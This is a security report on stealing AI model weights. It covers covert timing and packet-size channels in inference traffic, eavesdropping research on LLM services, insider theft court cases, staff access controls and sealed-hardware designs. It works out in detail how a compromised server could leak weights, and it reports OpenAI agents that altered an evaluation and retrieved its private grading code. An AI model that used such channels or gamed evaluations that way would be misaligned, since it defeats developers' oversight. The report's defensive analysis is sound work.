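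*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, rated channels by speed. It classed rates above 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It considered rates below one bit a second acceptable in most settings, and called for systems to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

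These thresholds suit documents on a single computer. At 100 bits a second, one server would need about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but 10,000 servers would need 93 days. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes even at the "acceptable" rate of one bit a second.

### How to calculate a channel's speed

In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen (1987) used Shannon's theory of communication to calculate how many bits a receiver learns from each observation. A defender can multiply this by the number of observations per second to get the leak rate. Noise reduces the bits learned per observation. A receiver who always tells a short pause from a long one correctly learns one bit each time. If network delays make him wrong 11% of the time, he learns half a bit, and if he is wrong half the time, he learns nothing.

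A 1993 guide in the US government series *The Rainbow Books* advises analysts to ignore noise, because they want the fastest speed a thief could reach. They count N(t), the number of different messages that fit into a time t, and calculate

speed = log₂ N(t) ÷ t, for very large t

If a server can send its next packet after either 20 or 40 milliseconds, it can encode messages in the pauses. In 40 milliseconds it can send two different messages (two short pauses or one long one), in 60 it can send three, in 80 five and in 100 eight. The number of possible messages grows by a factor of about 1.62 with every 20 milliseconds, which gives a maximum rate of about 35 bits a second. Using short and long pauses equally often would give 33 bits a second, so the best code uses short pauses more often.

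The guide applies this method to Secure Xenix, an operating system of the time. One program could signal to another by filling the table in which the system tracked files, and the other program could detect this by trying to open a file. That channel could carry 47.63 bits a second, and a second one, which used directories, could carry 0.512.

### A terabyte through the pauses

If a service streams 50 tokens a second to each customer, one per packet, and a client can tell apart four different pauses between packets, the timing of each packet can carry two bits and each stream can leak 100 bits a second. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces about 222 billion tokens, or roughly 51,000 such streams running around the clock. Together they could leak about 56 gigabytes a day.

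| How text leaves the service | Packets a day | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One token per packet | 222 billion | 18 days |
| Ten tokens per packet | 22 billion | 6 months |
| Whole 500-token answers | 444 million | 25 years |
| 128 answers bundled, ten tokens of each | 173 million | 63 years |

The figure of two bits per packet is an assumption that nobody has measured for a real service. Larger packets leave longer gaps, so a thief could use more than four different pauses, but even 1,000 distinguishable pauses would give only ten bits per packet. Sending fewer, larger packets is therefore a strong defence.

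Encryption does not hide when a packet leaves or how large it is. A thief who can watch the provider's outgoing network traffic sees the timing of every customer's packets, so he needs no accounts, unlike a thief who hides data in the text of the model's responses.

### What eavesdroppers learn from AI services

Researchers have studied these signals mainly as a threat to customers' privacy. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token from the size of its encrypted packet. A language model trained on sequences of token lengths could then guess sentences that fitted them. Assistants from many companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had this weakness.

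*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes three other studies of timing leaks. Speculative decoding produces easy tokens faster than hard ones, so the timing of tokens reveals properties of the text. The total response time reveals roughly how many tokens an answer contains, which can indicate the language of a translation. A quick reply can reveal that another customer recently sent a similar prompt, because some services reuse stored computation from earlier prompts.

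McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of a conversation. They sent each of 28 commercially available models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data and trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations. On 17 of the models, the best version of the software scored above 97% on a measure where they say random guessing would score 50%.

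Packet sizes revealed more than timing. One type of software averaged 89% across the 28 models using packet sizes alone and 71% using timing alone. The paper gives the average for sizes as 97%, which is close to the median of its results but well above their mean.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They projected that, on 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without a single false alarm. This is a long extrapolation, because for even half of the flagged conversations to concern the topic, the eavesdropper could raise no more than one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations, more than four times as many as the study collected for each model.

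In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models. From encrypted traffic alone, their software identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six types of prompt was used 76.7% of the time. For groups of AI agents working together, it identified which of ten types of task they were doing up to 90.7% of the time. The researchers ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic at its source, so internet delays did not affect the timing. The software only had to choose among models and tasks it had been trained on.

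None of these studies measured how fast weights could be stolen. Identifying one of ten models reveals at most 3.3 bits per conversation, and at that rate a thief who received all 444 million daily answers would need 15 years to collect a terabyte. However, the patterns in these studies arise by accident, and a server programmed to leak data could use pauses and packet sizes that are much easier to tell apart.

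### Padding and batching

After the researchers reported the token-length leak, Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, fixed it by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or told providers about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding, and Mistral did something similar with a new field called "p", according to Paganini in *AI chat privacy at risk*.

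Padding lowered the attack's score on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that this made the attack impractical with current techniques, although the score is still far above chance. Grouping five tokens per packet lowered the score for OpenAI's version of the model from 98.2% to 94.8% and worked much better on most of the other models they tested. Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

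Some companies already grouped tokens, probably to reduce the number of messages. The results varied.

| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1 | 98.6% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% |

Random padding protects customers but can help someone steal the weights. If the compromised server adds the padding, it can replace the random characters with encrypted pieces of the weights, which look just as random. If the padding averages 16 characters per token and each character carries six bits, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would leak a terabyte of weights in nine hours. The gateway therefore has to add the padding, after the provider enforces its outbound limit.

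### Sending at a fixed rate

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a filter for messages sent by AI agents. Rounding sending times to a grid was not enough, because about a fifth of the timing channel survived. When the filter released messages at a constant rate, the receiver could do no better than guess. The tests had only 20 trials per channel, and Metere works for the company behind the filter.

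Sending at a constant rate protects against an eavesdropper if the gateway sends filler whenever the next token is late. A colluding client can still see the delay, because he decrypts his own messages and knows which ones contain filler. The server could therefore signal to him by delaying tokens on purpose. To prevent this, the gateway would have to hold back enough text to cover any likely delay, or wait for the whole answer. Customers who stream their answers would then wait longer for the first word.

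### Bills, errors, logs and tool calls

The usage count attached to each answer can leak data, like the bill in Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem". The gateway can count the answer's tokens itself, but if the model's reasoning stays inside the data centre, it has to rely on the server for the length of the reasoning. A server that can report any number up to 8,000 could hide 13 bits in each count. At 444 million answers a day, that would leak a terabyte in less than four years. Reporting the count in steps of 1,000 would cut the leak to three bits per answer but make the bill less exact.

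A thief can also leak data by faking failures. An answer that stops early still matches the replay up to that point, so the thief can encode data in where he cuts it off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates this leak for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which would have about 96 hardware failures a day, based on Meta's published experience of training Llama 3. If answers run to 8,000 tokens, each faked failure carries up to 13 bits, for a total of about 1,200 bits a day. That is far too slow to steal weights but would leak an encryption key in about five hours. Software and overload failures would give the thief more opportunities, as would a choice of error codes.

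Monitoring data deserves more attention because servers send it constantly. Suppose each of 10,000 servers reports 20 readings, such as temperature and fan speed, every ten seconds. A thief who could alter eight bits of each reading unnoticed could leak 1.7 gigabytes a day and a terabyte in 19 months, similar to the 15 months estimated earlier for data hidden in words under a replay check. Cankaya and colleagues would rely on rules about what may leave the building to control such readings, because their device cannot verify whether a temperature reading is true. Keeping the monitoring system inside the protected area would avoid most of the problem.

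Administrators' remote connections are easier to limit. At 10 kilobits a second, a connection would take 25 years to transfer a terabyte, but it could still transfer a key in a fraction of a second.

AI agents also send tool calls, which are commands to other programs. A replay can check a command's wording, but the software that packages the command may choose details the model didn't, such as the order of its settings. A command with five named settings can list them in 120 orders, which is enough to leak almost seven bits. Metere's filter closes this channel by always sorting the settings the same way.

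### A gateway that rebuilds every message

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit between a data centre and the internet and rebuild all outgoing traffic. They intended it for international agreements on AI, under which an inspector would want to check that a data centre was not secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. The suspect is the data centre's operator, who controls every server, so the problem resembles that of a provider with compromised servers.

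The device replaces every part of a packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers and the connection's initial sequence number. Both sides supply random numbers for the replacements, because fixed values would be predictable and let attackers hijack connections. Both commit to their numbers before either sees the other's. The device then holds packets for about ten milliseconds and releases them on a schedule.

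The number of packets and their order can still leak data. On a 100-gigabit line, up to 625,000 small packets fit into each ten-millisecond window, so the number sent can carry 19 bits, and leaking a terabyte this way would take 130 years. The order can carry far more. Three packets for three customers can leave in six different orders, and 625,000 packets for different customers can leave in so many that the order could carry 11 million bits per window. Someone watching the line could then collect a terabyte in two hours. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the number of packets each connection sends in every window and the order in which connections take turns. The server could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

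Other researchers have built devices that rewrite headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, and they say the complete design still needs testing.

The one-way cables that Greenblatt proposed for incoming data would close another channel for leaks. On an ordinary connection, the server confirms what it has received, and it can leak information through the timing of those confirmations. A one-way link carries no confirmations, though it needs another way to recover lost data.

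### How small is negligible?

In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that it should be "relatively doable" to keep such channels negligible compared with the data a service legitimately sends, perhaps provided that the thief does not control the machines operating the cable. His design bundles 128 answers together and sends ten tokens of each at a time, so two bits of timing per message come to about 43 megabytes a day. This is only 0.1% of the traffic, even if the provider compresses its daily terabyte of text to 40 gigabytes.

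Without the bundling, he would be wrong, because at one token per packet the same signal carries 56 gigabytes a day, more than the compressed text.

Rinberg and colleagues instead assume that no such channels exist, so their limits apply only to leaks through the words. In the example above, a thief who used the pauses would finish in 18 days even if the replay check were perfect.

Pauses between packets could also carry more hidden data than the words. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor missed data hidden at 0.03 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, a 500-token answer hides 15 bits. If the service sent that answer in packets of ten tokens, two bits of timing per packet would add another 100 bits.

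### What nobody has measured

None of these researchers has measured how many bits a compromised server can send to a colluding client through a commercial service. The eavesdropping studies show that some patterns survive transmission over the internet, but not how many pause lengths a client could tell apart after the gateway and the network add their own delays. Cankaya and colleagues calculated their rates instead of measuring them.

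Detection is also untested. Even when nothing is being leaked, timing changes with the load, the length of the prompt and the way the server drafts tokens, so a monitor would need a baseline for each server. Tests of the replay monitor covered only words, and there is no comparable false-alarm rate for pauses.

Separate leaks also add up. The US criteria did not ask analysts to consider several channels together, but the 1993 guide says that a threat analysis of a system in use must do so. It gives adding the channels' speeds as the easiest approximation. A provider would add the leak rates through pauses, usage counts, failures and monitoring data to the rate at which data can be hidden in the output text. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that one inference server, one gateway device and one checking server would be enough for a demonstration. A first measurement could use that setup to find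 how much of a random file a client can recover in a day.

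## Court cases and incidents involving insiders

The insiders whom AI companies have caught used their badges, laptops and passwords to copy files or hide a recorder, and did not need covert channels. The cases vary widely in how much has been proved. A jury convicted one engineer, prosecutors have charged several others, and one company has sued a former employee. In two more cases, weights did leak, through people who had received them from the developer.

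### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps GPUs run machine learning efficiently, and the job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the first indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, probably because software that monitors known files would not recognise the new PDFs.

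The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips at once. None of the charges concerned model weights, although such documents could help someone planning to steal weights from Google's data centres.

Descriptions of how much material was taken vary with what people count. The first indictment alleged more than 500 files, and in February 2025 the US Department of Justice raised the figure to more than 1,000. The case the jury decided concerned more than 2,000 pages.

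Throughout this period, Google logged file transfers and ran software that monitored some of the data leaving its network. It also compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where the employee logged in, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and went again in late 2023 to promote a start-up he had founded. During the later trip, a colleague scanned Ding's badge several times at Ding's office in the United States, so the badge log showed his card in use there while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

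In June 2022, weeks after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models, and he did not tell Google about the company or the job offer.

Google caught one upload quickly. On 2 December 2023, Ding sent more files to another personal account, and by 8 December an investigator was questioning him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

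Google found the other uploads by accident. On about 29 December, it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company cut off his access, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that it found the uploads while searching his network history. The first was 19 months old, and although Google had been recording the evidence throughout, nobody had connected it.

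### What the courts decided

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Prosecutors showed that he applied to a Chinese government "talent plan" and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

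His lawyers argued that he had made many plans but carried out few of them. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," one told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

On 20 August, a federal judge threw out half of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The copying covered by the verdict ended in April 2023, and the talent plan application came late that year. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

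The seven trade-secret convictions stand for now. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison, although each count carries up to ten years. He also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. At the sentencing the judge called the same conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". This seems inconsistent with his August ruling, but the two descriptions can both be true, since Ding copied files steadily for a year and never did much with them.

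The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts against Ding, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Ding's lawyers describe Zhisuan as defunct, so the sanctions may have little effect on it.

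### The recorder at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage, and everything in it is still an allegation. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined the company in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the criminal complaint alleges that he entered the room without authority around 28 September and hid the device there, wrapped in toilet paper and with its contents encrypted.

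Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded him near the room several times, and that on 5 October he went in and checked behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended. Investigators also say he searched for meeting rooms and executives' locations. In a chatbot account linked to his wife, they found questions about building and hiding a recorder.

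FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI made that statement two weeks after the discovery, while the investigation was still under way.

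Talk of spying has gone further than the charge itself. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with the case, but that the published material alleged no motive and no direction by a foreign government. Prosecutors then told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that more serious charges might follow. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

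At first, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of spying or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, or that he was working for another country's government. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. The statements could both be true if he had the material for his work, as an engineer normally would. Tse then agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

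The device behind the television went unnoticed for about two days. He may have been recording colleagues for longer than the complaint suggests, because the recordings cover dozens of meetings, which is a lot for one room in two days. Any recordings made before 28 September would confirm this.

A limit on outbound data would not have made any difference, because an hour of compressed speech takes up about 14 megabytes and can be carried out of the building on a device in someone's pocket.

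### A company's claims and another set of charges

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot and accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint alleged that in July he copied confidential material from his work laptop to a personal system, renamed and compressed files, and deleted his browsing history to hide what he had done. xAI said he admitted taking files when it confronted him in mid-August, about three weeks after the copying.

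These are xAI's allegations in a civil suit. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but the order did not decide whether the allegations are true. If xAI's account is right, it caught the copying far faster than Google did in its own case.

The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a third criminal case, in which a grand jury indicted three San Jose engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and for obstructing justice. Prosecutors say that confidential data went to unauthorised locations, including Iran. These too are only charges, with no mention of AI model weights.

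### Weights that recipients leaked

RAND counted two leaks of weights, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024, and neither began with a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its decision to share the models with researchers. It sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

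In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only as a service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model.

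The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a rare real-world use of the kind of forensic label that Brown and colleagues later tested. Mistral announced the source of the leak quickly, but Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified it.

In both cases the developer had handed over complete copies, so outbound limits and replay checks on its own servers could not have protected the weights. The same weakness exists wherever a company installs its model on a customer's or partner's machines, unless sealed hardware keeps the host from accessing the weights.

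These models were also much smaller than today's best private ones. The table shows how long each leak would take through a connection limited to one terabyte a day, as in earlier calculations. The times are based on the assumptions that Ding's pages were plain text and that the Mistral copy used half a byte per parameter.

| What leaked | Approximate size | Time at one terabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
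| Ding's 2,000 pages | 6 megabytes | Half a second |
| One hour of recorded speech | 14 megabytes | 1.2 seconds |
| Mistral's 70-billion-parameter model | 35 gigabytes | 50 minutes |
| Meta's largest LLaMA model | 130 gigabytes | 3 hours |

A cap designed for multi-terabyte weights would let any of these through before staff had finished a meeting about it.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that works inside a company has an account, permissions and access to internal machines, much like an employee. Some of OpenAI's agents misused this access in July 2026. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers on 19 July. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved the private code that graded it. No weights were reported stolen, but agents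 that can run commands on research machines already have some of the access that a human thief would need to gain.

The threat of prison does not deter agents as it can deter human insiders, and five cooperating agents could defeat a rule that two accounts must approve a sensitive action if they controlled both accounts. But a company can record everything an agent writes and every command it runs, which it could never do with Ding.

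### What the cases say about detection

Ding's case provides a rare check on Brown and colleagues' guesses about the daily chance that a provider notices a theft. His main series of uploads lasted 346 days. If Google had had a 1% chance of noticing each day, he would have had only a 3% chance of completing them undetected. At 0.1%, the lower and more pessimistic of the two guesses, his chance would have been about 71%, so his success fits that guess much better.

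One case is weak evidence, and documents are a poor proxy for weights. A monitor would have a much better chance of noticing the theft of terabytes of weights than the few megabytes Ding moved in scattered uploads. Public cases also create a bias in the other direction, because they include only thieves who were caught and so make companies look more observant than they are. Ding himself might not have been caught if he had not appeared on a public stage in Beijing.

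The threat of punishment also depends on speed. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight to China. Agents arrested Alfozan three days before the date on his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. His lawyers say he intended to stay and had a citizenship interview in November. Prosecutors in his case pointed to Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the United States before being charged. A company that takes 19 months to notice a theft, as Google did, will usually be too late for an arrest.

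The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and the 2026 prosecutions described here concern documents and recordings. Nobody in these cases has alleged that data was smuggled out in a model's answers. People with a laptop or a complete copy of the weights had no reason to use that method. Theft through answers would also leave few of the traces that exposed these cases, since the accomplice would look like a paying customer and the logged conversations would look ordinary. Unless the provider had been replaying answers to check them, it would probably learn of the theft only when someone else began using the model.

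## Staff access controls and sealed hardware under test

An employee who can open the weights file or change the software on an inference server can steal the weights without hiding them in answers to customers. To prevent this, a provider can limit access to a few staff, or run the model inside hardware that hides the weights even from the people who operate the machines. Researchers have repeatedly attacked this hardware and published the results, while the recommended staff controls rest mostly on expert judgement.

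### Fewer copies and fewer people

A thief needs only one badly guarded copy of the weights, so RAND (2024) recommends keeping them in a few centrally managed places where researchers cannot make their own copies. Any deliberate copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. This advice belongs to the third of RAND's five security levels, the lowest one meant to withstand dishonest employees.

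Even authorised staff should not be able to read the weights directly. RAND describes three ways for them to work without doing so.

Most staff can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns tokens. The checks have to be thorough, because even a function that returns a single weight could let someone copy the model by calling it a trillion times.

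Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server with a small outbound data allowance. RAND suggests keeping total outbound data below 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives the example of up to 50 accounts that can each send out one gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model these figures conflict, because 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the weights. The table shows how long a theft would take if several account holders colluded and used their full quotas.

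| Accounts working together | Full one-terabyte model | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 17 years | 1 year |
| 50 | 20 months | 5 weeks |

The quota protects well against one dishonest researcher but poorly against an outsider who has stolen everyone's passwords. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

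Researchers who need complete freedom can work in a sealed room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. This works because people can carry very little out in their heads or on paper, though RAND expects it will become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying a device.

RAND would let at most 100 people access the servers with an allowance, 50 enter the sealed room and 20 copy the weights. Permissions would expire unless someone renewed them.

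RAND's fourth level adds a hardware cap that limits the data leaving the protected machines each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, the cap is 50 gigabytes, and a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would reach it in 72 minutes. Each protected machine or room can have its own cap, so the provider could stay within the limit all year by spreading its customers over 7,300 of them. Like separate caps for each site, this arrangement fails against a thief who breaks into them all.

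### Approval by two people

RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, with no emergency override. At RAND's fourth security level, changes to the code that handles the weights must also wait at least 24 hours. Without this delay, a thief who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a change on one and approve it on the other overnight. At the fifth level, nobody may work on the machines alone.

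A simple calculation shows why the number of people and the second approval both matter. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 (an invented figure) would help a thief, and that employees decide independently.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that at least two would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

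A two-person rule cuts the risk about a hundredfold when 20 people have access, but only by a little more than half when 1,000 do.

Employees may not decide independently, though, because one can recruit another. RAND also points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and adapt the story to the target's beliefs. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might get a request that seems to come from campaigners for openness, and two colleagues who share that view might both agree to it.

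The same reasoning applies to the outbound cap and the replay checker. An administrator who runs the inference servers and can also raise the cap, or see which answers the checker will replay, could steal the weights without an accomplice. Separate teams should therefore run the servers, the cap and the checker, and no manager or password should control all three. RAND recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold if all the others fail. Layers run by the same administrator are not independent, because that administrator could be the thief. RAND also recommends sending the logs through one-way connections to a separate network, so that the people who run the servers cannot erase them.

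### A guarded zone for the weights

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every machine that handles the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a guarded zone with a physical limit on outgoing data. Each zone occupies a single building. Staff must use encrypted storage devices to carry out data too large for the limit.

Only approved, signed software runs inside the zone, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers work outside it on a wider protected network, where AI models can also run experiments on confined machines that do not hold the weights.

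The standard sorts staff into five tiers by how close their jobs bring them to the weights. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. They enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in. The rooms have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from the top tier. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither approver holds all of it.

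Under the two-person rule, a site with a room staffed around the clock needs about ten people, allowing for shifts and holidays. Ten sites would need about 100 people in the most trusted tier, and the company would have to rescreen them every 13 months.

Private companies also cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can, and Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need government help. They are unsure whether a company can meaningfully certify its own buildings, or whether laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

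The design does not fit a public cloud service as it stands. The wider network has no outside connections, because Thiergart and colleagues designed it for training and for a company's own use of its models. They also acknowledge that the cap on the zone works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, which is often not the case at a busy commercial service.

### What anyone has measured

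RAND and the SL5 draft give little evidence on how much these controls reduce theft. RAND set its limits of 100, 50 and 20 people by consulting experts, who disagreed about the numbers.

RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This suggests that training staff to report concerns could help catch some thieves earlier. But the study covers only people who were caught, and it does not show how many innocent colleagues behave the same way. If most people who seem troubled at work are honest, most reports would be false alarms.

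RAND says that some integrity tests deter misconduct, but it is unclear how well they predict who will steal. RAND also recommends decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, though it notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

RAND recommends running a program inside the protected area that constantly tries to reach the internet, and having a team try to smuggle data out. A company that recorded what share of these attempts its staff noticed, and how quickly, would have better evidence about its own defences than anything RAND or the SL5 draft offers. It could also use the results to replace the guessed daily chance of detection in the earlier theft calculations with a measured one.

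### How sealed hardware releases the key

Even with access rules, somebody still controls the machine. Confidential computing aims to let that person run it without being able to read what is inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a five-step design for serving AI models this way.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
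2. The inference server starts a sealed area, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory and prevents the operating system and debugging tools from reading it.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs it with a secret key that only genuine hardware holds. This signed statement is called an attestation. It also contains a new public key, whose private half never leaves the sealed area.
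4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it back.
5. The sealed area unlocks the key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and begins to answer customers.

An administrator who intercepts the message in step 4 cannot open it. If he changes the software, its fingerprint changes too, and the key service does not send the key.

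### Which insiders it stops

The design protects the weights from people who control the machine, but not from people who control the key service's rules or the approved software.

| Insider | Can this person get the weights? |
|---|---|
| Cloud administrator with full control of the server's ordinary software | No, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Technician who steals a storage drive | No, because the weights on it are encrypted |
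| Person who can edit the key service's rules | Yes, by granting access to themselves |
| Person who builds or signs the approved software | Yes, by adding a leak before anyone approves it |
| Cloud company that also runs the key service | Yes, by bypassing the rules |
| Employee with an unencrypted copy left over from training | Yes |

The controls described earlier are needed for the people in the last four rows. If the build process always gives exactly the same result, two teams can build the software separately from the same source code and check that their results match, so that one dishonest builder cannot add anything undetected. A rule change should need two approvals. The company should destroy the unencrypted weights once it has encrypted them, or do the training inside sealed hardware as well.

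Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to put the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the company can then decrypt the weights. Running the key service on a machine belonging to the weights' owner avoids this, though the owner has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is running it inside the sealed area, which RAND's two highest levels effectively require. This is hard to engineer because some sealed areas lose their data when they shut down.

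Old software is another danger. If the company finds a flaw in an approved program but forgets to take the program off the list, a thief can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), which covers the chip maker AMD's version of the technology, describes the general limit: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

The approved program also has to read prompts from untrusted clients. A bug in the code that reads them could let a client take control inside the sealed area, where the weights are unencrypted. The provider therefore still needs the outbound cap and the replay check, which are designed for a compromised server.

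### Extending the seal to GPUs

Most of the computing happens on GPUs, so the sealed area has to include them. Some GPUs can decrypt data and attest to their own software. In the simplest design, the weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and the main processor only passes them along. In another design, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own sealed area and encrypts them again for the GPU, so both chips have to be secure. A GPU without these features can still be attached to a sealed area on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure.

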